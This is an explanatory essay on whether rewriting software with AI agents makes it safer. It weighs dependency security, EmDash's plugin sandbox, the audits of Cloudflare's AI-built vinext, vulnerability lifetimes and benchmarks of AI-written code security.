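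An agent that writes the code itself may copy a library without its later fixes. Karpathy's agent read the current source of torchao, so it could start with every fix made up to that day and would miss only later ones. A model working from memory may reproduce an older version, with flaws the maintainers have since fixed. gu-log warns that extracted code won't receive the original's security patches, and that an agent can misread what the original was meant to do.

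### Keeping the package and limiting what it can do

Owners could have avoided the March malware without rewriting anything. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version of every package and a checksum of its contents, so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and fetched the latest. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program and its dependencies, avoided the malware because the image used fixed versions.

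PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that refuses any version published within, say, the past three days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in under three hours, so a cooldown would have kept them out. But three days is too long to wait for an urgent patch, since attacks on WordPress began about 90 minutes after the July release. PyPI therefore advises letting security fixes through immediately, as Dependabot does by default.

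Cooldowns also rely on someone else installing a new version first. McMahon's computer crashed because it fetched the new version within minutes. If everybody waited three days, detection would depend much more on the researchers who scan new packages for PyPI.

Chevalier-Boisvert would rather limit what a program can access. On Linux or macOS, a script from a stranger's repository can normally read everything in the user's home directory, on a computer that may also hold banking details. Phone apps have to ask permission. Chevalier-Boisvert wants every program to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to files and other resources unless the user allows it. A compromised package in a tight sandbox could reach few credentials to steal. The computer's owner could keep the library, its fixes and its alerts, and lose much less in an attack.

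### EmDash and WordPress plugins

WordPress has a similar problem with plugins, and Cloudflare used it as a reason to build a new system. In April 2026 the company released a preview of EmDash, an open-source publishing system that it calls the "spiritual successor" to WordPress. Taylor and Kane write in *Introducing EmDash* that the company's coding agents had worked on the project for two months, after an earlier project, vinext, used AI to rebuild the web framework Next.js. EmDash is meant to offer what WordPress does but contains none of its code.

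A WordPress plugin runs as part of WordPress and has direct access to the site's database and files. If the charity installs a plugin that shows a photo gallery, a flaw in the gallery can expose the donor list. In EmDash, each plugin runs in its own sandbox and comes with a manifest, a list of what it needs to do. Taylor and Kane give the example of a plugin that emails the editors when someone publishes a post. The plugin can read content and send email, and the system blocks everything else. A plugin that needs the internet has to name the exact host it will contact.

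A gallery plugin under these rules couldn't access the donor list. The benefit is smaller for plugins that need sensitive data. A plugin that emails receipts to donors needs their addresses and permission to send email, so a malicious version could still send the addresses to somebody else.

To support the design, Taylor and Kane say that 96% of security issues for WordPress sites originate in plugins. The figure appears to come from Patchstack, a WordPress security company, which found that 96% of new vulnerabilities reported in 2024 were in plugins. Plugins' share of break-ins could be quite different, because in Patchstack's figure a flaw in a plugin with a hundred users counts as much as one in a plugin with a million. The two flaws of July 2026 were in WordPress itself, so isolating plugins would have made no difference.

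Matt Mullenweg, the co-founder of WordPress, replied on his blog, ma.tt. He says that a plugin's power to change every part of a site is "a feature, not a bug", and that the sandbox doesn't work for what most WordPress plugins do. This is his best point, because owners install plugins to add shops, change the login process or rearrange the editing screen, and a manifest that grants all that access leaves the sandbox little to block. But the argument doesn't apply to the many plugins that need very little access.

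Mullenweg also says that the plugin security works only on Cloudflare, and he suspects that the company built EmDash to sell more of its services. Taylor and Kane say that EmDash runs on any server with Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, but the plugin isolation they describe uses a Cloudflare feature called Dynamic Workers. An owner who hosts EmDash elsewhere should check whether plugins are still isolated.

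He otherwise mostly praised the product, calling it "very solid" and saying he would be surprised if it didn't reach tens of thousands of sites, though he also found that "stuff breaks at the edges". He thinks WordPress will be able to use AI to fix the problem of flawed plugins within 18 months, or by around October 2027. Even if he's right about accidental flaws, a sandbox would still be useful against a plugin whose developer turns malicious or has their account stolen.

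### Which benefits come from the design

EmDash has some advantages because of how it works and others only because it is new.

| Advantage | Comes from | Remains once attackers know the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins can do only what their manifest lists | Design | Yes |
| Themes can't perform database operations | Design | Yes |
| Users log in with passkeys by default, so there are no passwords to steal | Design | Yes |
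| Few old plugins and sites to stay compatible with | Being new | Yes, but it shrinks as people build on EmDash |
| Attackers haven't had years to study it | Being new | No |

The first three would be just as valuable if people had written EmDash by hand over five years. An agent told to copy WordPress faithfully would have copied its plugin system too, so the new code would have had the same weakness. AI made it easy to start again, but someone still had to choose the safer design.

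WordPress could in principle isolate its plugins too, but it has about 62,000 of them, written on the assumption that they can access everything, and many would stop working. This is the strongest reason for a fresh start, because patching can't remove a weakness that thousands of other programs depend on. However, an EmDash owner starts without those plugins and with a core that has not been in use for long. The sandbox is part of that new code, and a flaw in it could undo the main advantage on every site that relies on it.

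EmDash is also a shared product, so its users would share repairs, which the charity can't do with its private site. The charity can borrow EmDash's idea of restricting access without adopting the product. Its volunteer could ask the agent to give the public pages a database account that can't read the donor list, and to run any outside code separately with as little access as possible. An SQL injection in the search box would then expose the public pages' data but not the donors' records. None of this requires unusual or secret code, but the volunteer has to know to ask for it and test that it works.

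## The case for software that has been attacked and repaired

The charity's new site could copy EmDash's restrictions and still lack the fixes that WordPress's developers have made in response to years of attacks. Critics of rewrites say that many of these fixes appear only in the code. An agent that works from a program's visible behavior will leave them out.

### Repairs that nobody wrote down

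Louis Nyffenegger, who teaches people to find flaws in web software, made this argument in a March essay for his company, PentesterLab (2026). Mature programs contain odd conditions, strict checks and cautious default settings that look like clutter. He calls them "scars" because developers added them after an attack, a failure or a researcher's report. Ordinary users never notice them, since they matter mostly when someone sends strange input.

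His example is url-parse, a JavaScript package that splits a web address into parts, such as the host (the site's name) and the path to a page. Programs often use the result to decide whether an address is safe. For instance, the charity's site might send donors back after a payment only if the return address is on its own host. If url-parse and the donor's browser identify different hosts in the same address, the check can approve a link to an attacker's site.

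The package was smaller and cleaner than older parsers, and programmers came to download it millions of times a week. It then received six CVE numbers in under two years, all involving unusual address formats that, according to PentesterLab, older parsers already handled.

People wrote url-parse by hand, so the example is about new code in general, not AI-written code. The example also leaves out how many flaws the older parsers had over the same period.

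Nyffenegger goes too far in saying that the oddities in mature code are "not accidents". Old programs also keep code for features that hardly anyone uses, and that code has flaws of its own. But it's hard to tell a vital check from a leftover without knowing why someone added it, and an agent asked for a cleaner version may drop both.

### How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js

The best-documented test of this argument is vinext. It imitates Next.js, a framework for building websites that millions of developers use. Vercel maintains Next.js and sells hosting for sites built with it. Cloudflare competes for the same customers, and in February 2026 it released vinext to let them run existing Next.js sites without Next.js. Cloudflare did not write all of the underlying code from scratch, because vinext is built on Vite, a popular build tool.

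In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager, describes spending a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, Anthropic's model. He then gave Claude one task at a time, and it wrote the code and the tests. He accepted each change if the tests passed; otherwise, Claude used the errors to try again. Other agents reviewed the changes and responded to the reviews.

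The first code dates from 13 February, and basic pages worked by that evening. By the third day, vinext could put sites on Cloudflare's servers. Faulkner spent the rest of the week on unusual cases and further tests. The job took more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model fees.

The project had over 1,700 small tests and 380 tests in a real browser, some copied from Next.js's own collection. By Cloudflare's count, vinext covered 94% of the Next.js interface. Faulkner says the method depended on good documentation, a thorough set of existing tests, a solid build tool and a capable model, and would have worked much less well if any one had been missing. Few rewrites start with all four, and the charity's volunteer would have to work out what the old site does and then write tests for it.

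Cloudflare was open about the risks. Faulkner called vinext "experimental" and said it had not yet handled meaningful traffic at scale. On the project's front page, *vinext*, Cloudflare warned that humans had not reviewed most of the code line by line. Even so, Cloudflare offered it as a drop-in replacement in its announcement and mentioned a customer already running it in production, on a beta version of the US government site CIO.gov.

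### Two audits within days

Vercel's security team examined vinext almost immediately. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch (@rauchg), announced that the team had confirmed seven vulnerabilities and reported them privately to Cloudflare.

The security company Hacktron ran its AI agents on the code overnight and got 45 findings. Pedhapati and Jaiswal's *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext* lists the 24 that remained after they dropped false positives and minor issues and checked the rest by hand.

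| Severity | Vercel | Hacktron's list |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 7 |
| Medium | 2 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 3 |
| Informational | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 24 |

The two lists overlap, so together they contain fewer than 31 distinct flaws. Hacktron's 24 findings also reflect fewer than 24 separate mistakes, because many share a cause. All four critical findings involve data passing between visitors' requests. Pedhapati and Jaiswal warn that their agents often misjudged severity, but stand by the critical ratings.

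The worst problem was data leaking between simultaneous users. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep each visitor's details separate, but in some conditions vinext kept them in a place that all requests shared. While the server waited for a database to return one visitor's data, a second visitor's details could replace the first's. On a site like the charity's, one donor might then see another's account. The tests missed this because they sent only one request at a time.

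The other flaw came from a missing safeguard in caching, which means saving an answer so that the server can reuse it. This is safe for a public page, but a saved donor's profile could be sent to someone else. Next.js therefore avoids sharing saved answers when a request carries login details. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that this rule grew out of real incidents and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. The new code followed the public description of caching and lacked the rule, so it could show one user's private data to everyone who asked afterwards.

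The caching flaw fits Nyffenegger's argument almost perfectly. The leak between users fits less well, because it came from the way vinext passed data between its own parts. It looks more like an ordinary mistake in new code than a repair that Cloudflare failed to copy. Pedhapati and Jaiswal don't blame AI alone, because in their audits, first versions written by people are "just as fragile".

Several other findings resemble the url-parse flaws. Different parts of vinext read the same address differently, so the part that checked logins could fail to recognise a protected page that another part then displayed. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Opennextjs/Cloudflare package* lists a similar flaw this year in OpenNext, an older tool for running Next.js sites on other companies' servers. That flaw affected only sites that had turned on an optional feature.

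Everyone who reported flaws in vinext had something to gain. Vercel was criticising a rival's product. Hacktron sells security testing, and Vercel had paid its team $170,000 for finding ways around the Vercel firewall's protection against React2Shell, an earlier flaw. These interests may explain why the audits came so quickly and why Rauch made a point of calling vinext "vibe-coded". They are a weaker reason to doubt that the flaws were real, since anyone could read the code and Cloudflare later fixed the flaws.

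### Why 1,700 tests missed a broken login check

A third company found another serious flaw. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) explains that vinext ignored one accepted way of writing the code that runs before a page loads, where developers often put login checks. The checks worked during development but were dropped from the finished site without warning.

Next.js had a test for a closely related failure, but Cloudflare had not copied it. The team had chosen features for vinext to support, one by one, and then copied matching tests. Since other tests already covered this feature, nobody copied the one for when part of it is missing. Sanglé-Ferrière, whose company sells automated code review, says vinext then needed a file-by-file check of more than 365 directories of Next.js tests. He also claims "hundreds" of bugs and security issues but gives no breakdown.

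Copying the full set of tests would have caught the broken login check, but not the caching flaw, because no test covered the relevant caching rule. An agent could still have found that rule by reading the public Next.js source code. Losing such rules is harder to avoid when someone replaces a closed product, such as subscription software that runs on the vendor's servers, because the agent can see only how the product behaves.

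More generally, developers can write tests only for the problems they think of. A functional test checks that something happens, such as a donor seeing their own receipts, but security depends on a huge number of things never happening. Years of attacks show developers more of what they need to test for. Having a model write code that passes the existing tests doesn't necessarily do that.

Nyffenegger suggests a way to recover some of the lost knowledge. Once a rewrite works, its developer should learn what caused each published vulnerability in the original and write a test for it. The developer should then compare the two programs and check whether each difference affects security. The charity's volunteer could have an agent do most of this using WordPress's CVE records. This method would miss fixes that WordPress never announced, although comparing the rewrite with WordPress's source code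 might find some of them.

### From experiment to version 1.0

Cloudflare began patching soon after the first reports. Pedhapati and Jaiswal received no acknowledgement but saw the problems they reported get fixed. Sanglé-Ferrière contributed a repair for the login check, and two more patches followed.

By May, Cloudflare had acknowledged in the project's instructions for coding agents that the project had "repeatedly shipped fixes that diverged from Next.js", and it now told agents to look for an existing Next.js test first. In *Confession Density Isn't Bug Density*, MarisollieNULL expected from this admission that flaws would be easy to find, but tried about thirty requests on four test sites and found none. The code by then included dozens of tests copied from Next.js, and some of its checks cited past security advisories. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one pseudonymous bug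 hunter who describes the search as far from exhaustive, but it suggests that Cloudflare had started to do roughly what Nyffenegger recommends.

ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the first beta arrived in July, around 20 weeks after the famous week. In August, Cloudflare was recommending vinext as the default way to run Next.js on its servers, although it was still in beta. But a September copy of the project's description, in Best of JS's *vinext*, advises caution in production and names OpenNext as the safer choice. It also says that humans now review changes before accepting them.

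Version 1.0 followed on 28 September, and Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes it as "production-ready". The spring audits are poor evidence about this version, which has had months of repairs, but better evidence about what a week's work produces. Cloudflare took about seven and a half months to go from the first code to 1.0, and the $1,100 covers only the first week.

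Vercel, Hacktron and others audited vinext for free because it was famous and its code was public. The charity's volunteer would have to pay for an audit or run one with an AI agent, and then judge which findings were real, which Pedhapati and Jaiswal call the hard part.

### Next.js's own record

Years of repair have not rid Next.js of serious flaws. In March 2025 its developers fixed CVE-2025-29927, which let attackers skip login checks in a site's middleware, the code that runs before a page loads. Intruder's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) gives it a severity of 9.1 out of 10. The developers had to fix four major versions, 12 to 15, so the flaw had survived several major releases. Auditors later found the same general kind of flaw in vinext.

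In August 2026, Next.js patched two critical flaws that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. One affected sites hosted on Windows, and the other affected sites that processed AVIF images, according to The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

Supporters of rewrites got their most useful example in May, when Vercel and the developers of React, the library underneath Next.js, disclosed a dozen flaws, six of them rated high severity. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* states that the latest version of vinext had none of them because it works differently in the affected areas. A site owner who had moved to vinext avoided a round of urgent patching.

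Part of this advantage, however, came from missing features. One reason Cloudflare gives is that vinext had no mechanism for resuming partly prepared pages. By September the project listed that mechanism among the features it was working to add. As vinext adds the rest of Next.js's features, it will have more places for similar mistakes. The charity's site, by contrast, can permanently do without most of WordPress's features.

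The Next.js team (2026) counted 6 security advisories for the framework in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 17 November. The team also says that the framework is "more secure today than it's ever been". Both can be true, because an advisory records the discovery of a flaw and usually its repair. The team attributes the rise to AI, which has made it easy to find old mistakes that nobody had noticed or thought worth exploiting.

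The developers found that 70% of the 2026 flaws were in code at least a year old, and 43% in code at least three years old. This shows that many mistakes survive for years in heavily used software, but it doesn't show that old code is worse, because the developers don't say how old the code is overall. If 90% of the code were at least a year old (an invented figure), the newer 10% would have produced 30% of the flaws, nearly four times as many per line as the old code. If 70% were that old, the rates would be equal.

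Next.js also gets more security work because it is popular, according to its developers. They pay researchers for reports, and run one bot that looks for vulnerabilities and another that attacks each proposed change before they accept it. They also hired the security firm Trail of Bits for a manual audit, which found issues that everything else had missed. Many of the year's most serious flaws were in outside libraries, especially those for images, and the developers are replacing some of these libraries with safer ones. Cloudflare could do most of this for vinext, but a charity could afford very little of it.

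November also brought reports of serious flaws in software even older than Next.js. Cloudflare's *nginx2root* (2026) covers five flaws in nginx, one of the most widely used web servers, that could let a stranger run code on a server. The same day, Cloudflare (2026) published protections for a critical flaw in PHP's default way of tracking visitors' sessions. Rewriting the charity's site would not have avoided these flaws if the new version still ran on nginx and PHP.

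### How long flaws stay hidden

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the RAND study that gave the 6.9-year average for zero-days, is the best-known evidence on how long a flaw can stay secret. Ablon and Bogart obtained more than 200 zero-days from a group that had found them privately. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years after discovery, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years (SiliconANGLE, 2017). The flaws had been in the software even longer, since the measurement starts when someone finds them.

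Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the sample is small and "potentially idiosyncratic" because it came from one source. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a representative of Exodus, a company that supplies such flaws, puts the average closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The data also predate AI tools that search for flaws, which have probably shortened these times. But even one year is a long time for a popular product to contain a flaw that somebody knows how to exploit.

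Flaws can last for years and still become rarer as code ages. Google (2024) describes their number as falling exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive material:

flaws remaining = flaws at the start × e^(−t/λ)

Here t is the age of the code in years, λ is the average lifetime of a flaw, and e is about 2.718. If the average lifetime is four years (an invented figure), 78% of the original flaws remain after one year, 37% after four and 8% after ten. Half are gone in a little under three years. Google says a large 2022 study of vulnerability lifetimes confirmed the pattern.

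RAND's figures fit this curve fairly well, though they measure time from discovery rather than from when the code was written. With an average of 6.9 years, an exponential decline would put the shortest quarter of lifetimes below 2.0 years and the longest quarter above 9.6.

Google studied memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program uses the computer's memory. They are common in older languages such as C and C++, while languages such as Rust prevent most of them. In Google's simulation, developers gradually switch to a memory-safe language for new code without rewriting most of the old code. The number of memory-safety flaws drops sharply even though the amount of unsafe code still grows a little, because people keep repairing flaws in the old code.

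Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's conclusion that the problem is "overwhelmingly with new code" and that rewrites bring smaller returns as the old code ages. But Google also recommended new code, provided that developers write it in a safer language. Its evidence therefore supports keeping old code that already works and designing new code better.

This applies only partly to the charity. WordPress is written mostly in PHP, which manages memory for the programmer, so its flaws are mostly not memory errors and may decline at a different rate. The estimates also include only flaws that people eventually found.

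Flaws disappear because people use the code, look for mistakes, report them and fix them, not because time passes. Ten years after a rewrite, the charity's private site could still contain nearly all the flaws it started with, plus any that the volunteer's later changes had added.

### Fewer flaws, found faster

The decline in flaws as code ages seems to conflict with the honeymoon effect, the long wait before a new product's first reported vulnerability. If new code has the most flaws, we might expect people to find them fastest at the start.

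But the number of discoveries depends on both how many flaws remain and how likely people are to find each one. Repairs reduce the number of flaws, while the chance of finding each remaining flaw rises as people learn the code, build tools for it and gain more from attacking it. The figures below are invented and describe a product whose developers fix every flaw they hear of and add no new code.

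| Age of product | Flaws remaining | Chance of finding each one in a month | Expected discoveries per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 15 | 2% | 0.3 |

When the product is new, people take about five months to find a flaw. A year later they find almost one a month, although fewer remain, a pattern called the honeymoon effect. After ten years they find only about one every three months, because so few are left. Real products also gain new code with each release, and new flaws with it, as WordPress did.

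The new product looks slightly safer than the ten-year-old one in the last column, even though it has nearly seven times as many flaws. That advantage depends entirely on each flaw's low chance of being found. If AI tools raised that chance to 2%, the same as for the old product, people would find two flaws a month instead of one every five months.

AI tools help people search old products too, as the 51 advisories for Next.js show. But if these tools doubled the chance for the ten-year-old product to 4%, discoveries would rise only to 0.6 a month. Researchers would make many of those discoveries, leading to patches.

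## How often AI-written code is vulnerable in tests

In the charity's invented figures, the AI-written site had 20 exploitable flaws and WordPress had 10. Whether that is a fair guess depends on how often AI models make security mistakes. In recent tests, models completed between about 12% and about 92% of tasks safely. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks, the tools the models could use and how researchers looked for flaws.

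### Three ways to look for flaws

Suppose an AI writes a page where donors download their receipts. The page takes a file name from the web address and sends back that file. If the code doesn't check the name, a stranger could fetch other files from the server, a weakness called path traversal.

Static analysis means scanning the code without running it. The scanner follows the file name from the web address to the command that opens the file, and raises an alarm if nothing in between makes the name safe. It can raise a false alarm if the site checks the name in a way the scanner doesn't recognise. It can also miss a flaw that it has no rule for. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) scanned Python code from seven older AI tools for 12 types of weakness. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, found no examples of six of the types, and had no rules for three of those six. The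 researchers asked GPT-4o to look for the six types instead, although GPT-4o had also written some of the code.

In a test attack, the tester runs the page and tries to misuse it. If the tester requests a file outside the receipts folder and the page returns it, the flaw is real. But the tester may not think to request another donor's receipt, which is inside the folder, and would then count the page as secure even if it returns such receipts to anyone. A page that crashes on every request would also pass the security tests. Careful researchers therefore report the functional-and-secure rate, which is the share of tasks in which the code both works and passes the security tests.

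In an expert review, a specialist could notice both problems. But reading code is slow, so reviewers cover few samples, and they can overlook a flaw in a long program. They may also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. If every receipt has a long random name that nobody could guess, one reviewer might count the missing permission check and another might not.

AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026) tested six models on 89 requests each, such as building a login form or handling uploaded files, without mentioning security. Five open-source scanners checked the 534 samples, and the author then reviewed every alarm. About one in four samples had a confirmed vulnerability. The true share is probably higher, because reviewing alarms removes false ones but doesn't reveal flaws that all five scanners missed.

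### Veracode's tests of single functions

The best-known early figure is from 2021, when Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first AI coding assistants. They chose 89 situations in which a programmer could easily introduce a dangerous type of weakness, and about 40% of Copilot's answers were vulnerable. This figure applies to risky situations rather than programming in general, and the models behind Copilot have changed completely since then.

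Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has run a similar test several times since 2025. It has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java) and four types of weakness:

- SQL injection, as in the WordPress flaw
- weak encryption
- cross-site scripting (XSS), in which text from an outsider runs as code in a visitor's browser
- log injection, in which text from an outsider creates false entries in a program's records

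Each task is a single function with part of its code missing and a comment describing what that part should do. The model fills in the missing code. The prompt includes nothing else from the program and doesn't mention security. Veracode's scanner then checks the result for the weakness the task was designed to expose.

Eleven models passed an average of 56% of the tasks in July 2026, according to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max did worst with 50%. The average was 55% both a year earlier and in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

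In October, the average rose to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. The best score had barely changed from a year earlier, when Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The difference is less than one task out of 80. Veracode (2026) nevertheless announced 73% as a record that broke "the previous high of 68%".

The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) notes that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the gain may come from a stronger set of models. Following one company's models over time avoids most of this problem.

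| | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 62% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 70% (GPT-5) | 68% (GPT-5.5) | 73% (GPT-6-Sol) |

Anthropic's score rose by 24 points in a year and OpenAI's by three. Other companies' models seem to be catching up to the level OpenAI reached in 2025.

### What the low scores for XSS and log injection mean

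Veracode's average pass rates in October were 87% for encryption and 84% for SQL injection, but 18% for XSS and 13% for log injection. In its July report, Veracode called similar results "an architectural limitation". A model can learn one safe way to write a database query and use it everywhere, but to prevent log injection it has to identify which data came from outside the program and track it through the code.

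Vonk couldn't reconcile these figures with the headline result, because the four types average about 50% but the overall average was 62%. The two sets of figures probably differ because they cover different models. In July, the headline 56% was the average of the 11 new models, while the charts for each type also included older models.

Each of the four vulnerability types has the same number of tasks, so a model's overall score is the average of its four scores. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 got every SQL and encryption task right, it would need to average 46% on XSS and log injection to reach 73% overall. If Veracode used its usual 80 tasks in October, the best models must therefore score far above the published averages on these two types. The limitation that Veracode described in July probably doesn't come from the models' architecture.

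A failed task may not be a real vulnerability either. The models are given only one function, so they "have no way of determining" which data is unsafe, according to Veracode's 2025 *GenAI Code Security Report*. If the charity's site cleans each donor's name as soon as it arrives, a later function can safely write the name to a log. A coding agent could open the other files and check. Veracode acknowledged in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) that it tested only the models, without an agent's tools.

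Veracode also doesn't check whether the code works. A function that never sends its query to the database would pass, because it can't contain an SQL injection. The company examined a small number of results by hand and found such cases extremely rare.

The July averages differed widely by language, at 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Veracode suspects Java's was lower because models learned unsafe patterns from the large amount of old Java code online. It didn't test WordPress's language, PHP, which also has a lot of old code online.

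### Whole backends

BaxBench is closer to what the charity's volunteer would ask for. The model has to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. It builds each of 28 applications once with each of 14 sets of programming tools, which makes 392 tasks. Researchers run each backend to check that it works, then attack it to test for 13 types of weakness.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran BaxBench and CWEval in *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation. CWEval, a test of single functions, has 119 tasks and also uses test attacks. Among other models, they tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small OpenAI model for programming, in four ways.

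| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Functions that work | Functions that work and are secure | Backends that work | Backends that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| Request for secure code | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| Model criticises and rewrites its answer | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| Model works as an agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

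The model improved most when it worked as an agent and could try out its code. The share of its single functions that were both functional and secure rose from 60.5% to 91.6%. This is good evidence against judging today's coding agents by tests of models that can't try out their code.

The improvement was much smaller for whole backends. More than 40% of the agent's backends didn't work, and those count as failures even if they were safe. The volunteer would notice a broken donation page and ask the agent to fix it, so the charity should care more about the working backends. About 28% of those had a flaw that the test attacks exposed, compared with 35% after an ordinary request. The flaws included path traversal, poor handling of passwords and missing permission checks, any of which could expose a donor list.

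Asking for secure code helped with single functions. Twenty functions that had failed the security test now passed, but six that had passed now failed. The researchers generated only one answer per task, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Having the model criticise its own work made the working code safer but broke a lot of code. In one task, the model replaced the requested type of encryption with a more modern one, and the test could no longer decrypt the result. BaxBench and CWEval both count such an answer as a failure. In a real project, the owner might have welcomed the better encryption and had the agent update the rest of the program.

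### Changes to existing projects

SusVibes tests agents on 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*. In each task, an agent writes a new version of a feature that once had a vulnerability. Tests then check whether the feature works and whether the old vulnerability has returned.

Songwen Zhao reported at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that the agent that produced the most working code solved 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of them. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable. Across 12 combinations of model and agent software, an average of less than 10% of solutions were secure.

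Zhao's team also told agents which types of weakness to watch for. This raised the secure rate by only about three percentage points and reduced the share of working solutions by up to seven. Endor Labs, a security company, later used SusVibes to rank agents and found vulnerabilities in about 83% of their code.

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four newer models in July 2026, using 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older test of short pieces of code. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the study.

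The newer models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. In several cases, a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote vulnerable code. Patir and colleagues found a similar gap. The four systems they tested averaged 86% to 97% on quizzes about secure programming but still wrote vulnerable code.

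Kabanov tried several ways to improve the results:

- An instruction to follow good security practice added one to eight percentage points on the SusVibes tasks.
- Asking the model to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. This is odd enough to suggest a problem with the set-up, such as a limit on time or length.
- Having the model first list likely threats raised the functional-and-secure rate to between 43% and 49%.
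- Adding a security review after that raised it to between 47% and 56%.

The last two steps together cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone. That would matter little to the charity, since even the first week of work on the much larger vinext was cheap. The volunteer could ask for both steps without understanding the code, but the results suggest that many flaws would remain.

Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for Kabanov's study but says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions. Veracode and Endor Labs also benefit when AI-written code looks dangerous. But Zhao's academic team reported lower scores than any of these companies did, so commercial interest can't be the main reason for the poor results.

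### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Test | What the model writes | How researchers check it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, October 2026 | Part of one function | Scanner | 62% on average, 73% for the best models |
| AppSec Santa | Short pieces of code | Scanners, with alarms examined by hand | About 75% |
| CWEval, run by Patir and colleagues | One function | Test attacks on working code | 61%, or 92% as an agent |
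| BaxBench, run by Patir and colleagues | A whole backend | Test attacks on working code | 34%, or 42% as an agent |
| SusVibes, reported by Zhao | Part of an existing project | Tests of whether the feature works and is secure | 12% for the agent with the most working code |
| Kabanov, reported by Lagonsin | Short pieces of code and parts of projects | Whether the code works and avoids the targeted flaw | 24% to 36%, or up to 56% with extra steps |

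These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because each is a share of something different. None of them measures how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable, since most of the researchers deliberately chose tasks where security mistakes are likely. Most code in an ordinary program does things like arranging a page or adding up totals, where there are fewer chances to make one.

Suppose the charity's new site has 500 functions, and 50 of them involve the kinds of risk that Veracode tests. If the model gets 38% of those 50 wrong, the site has 19 flaws, so fewer than 4% of its functions are vulnerable. That total is close to the 20 flaws assumed earlier, but it depends on the made-up figure of 50 risky functions. With 10, there would be about four flaws. Attackers couldn't exploit all of the flaws, since some would be in pages that only staff can open.

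Larger tasks are harder to pass because a single flaw fails the whole task. Suppose a model handles each risky step safely 95% of the time. It would pass 95% of tasks with one risky step, but only about 60% of backends with ten (0.95^10). Task size is probably one reason the same model did so much worse on BaxBench than on CWEval.

The tests also use different prompts. Veracode and AppSec Santa don't mention security in theirs, which is realistic for a volunteer who wouldn't know what to ask for. A professional developer would probably give more guidance and get somewhat better results.

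Patir and colleagues criticise most tests for still using scanners to check single functions for one type of weakness each. A good score may therefore mean only that the scanner missed weaknesses. The tests also cover few types of weakness and few languages, most often Python. Patir and colleagues refuse to give a BaxBench security score that ignores whether the code works, because broken backends would then count as secure.

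Veracode's four vulnerability types also don't include the worst flaws in vinext, which let one visitor's data reach another. A model could get a perfect score on Veracode's test and still write code with flaws like these.

### Comparisons with human programmers

Human programmers also write vulnerable code, so even a failure rate of 40% doesn't show that AI is worse. Few studies have compared the two directly. Morkonda and colleagues describe three such studies, all using early coding assistants, with conflicting results.

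Neil Perry and colleagues found that programmers who had an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those who didn't. Programmers also had more confidence in the security of AI-written code than in their own, which could make them check it less carefully.

Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found no significant difference. Their tasks involved managing the computer's memory directly in C, so the result may not apply to websites. Owura Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by a model with code written by people. The model did about as well overall, with small differences between types of weakness.

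Only the study by Asare's team resembles the charity's situation, in which an agent would write all the code. In the other two, people programmed with an assistant and could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. All three studies are too old to settle how today's agents compare with people.

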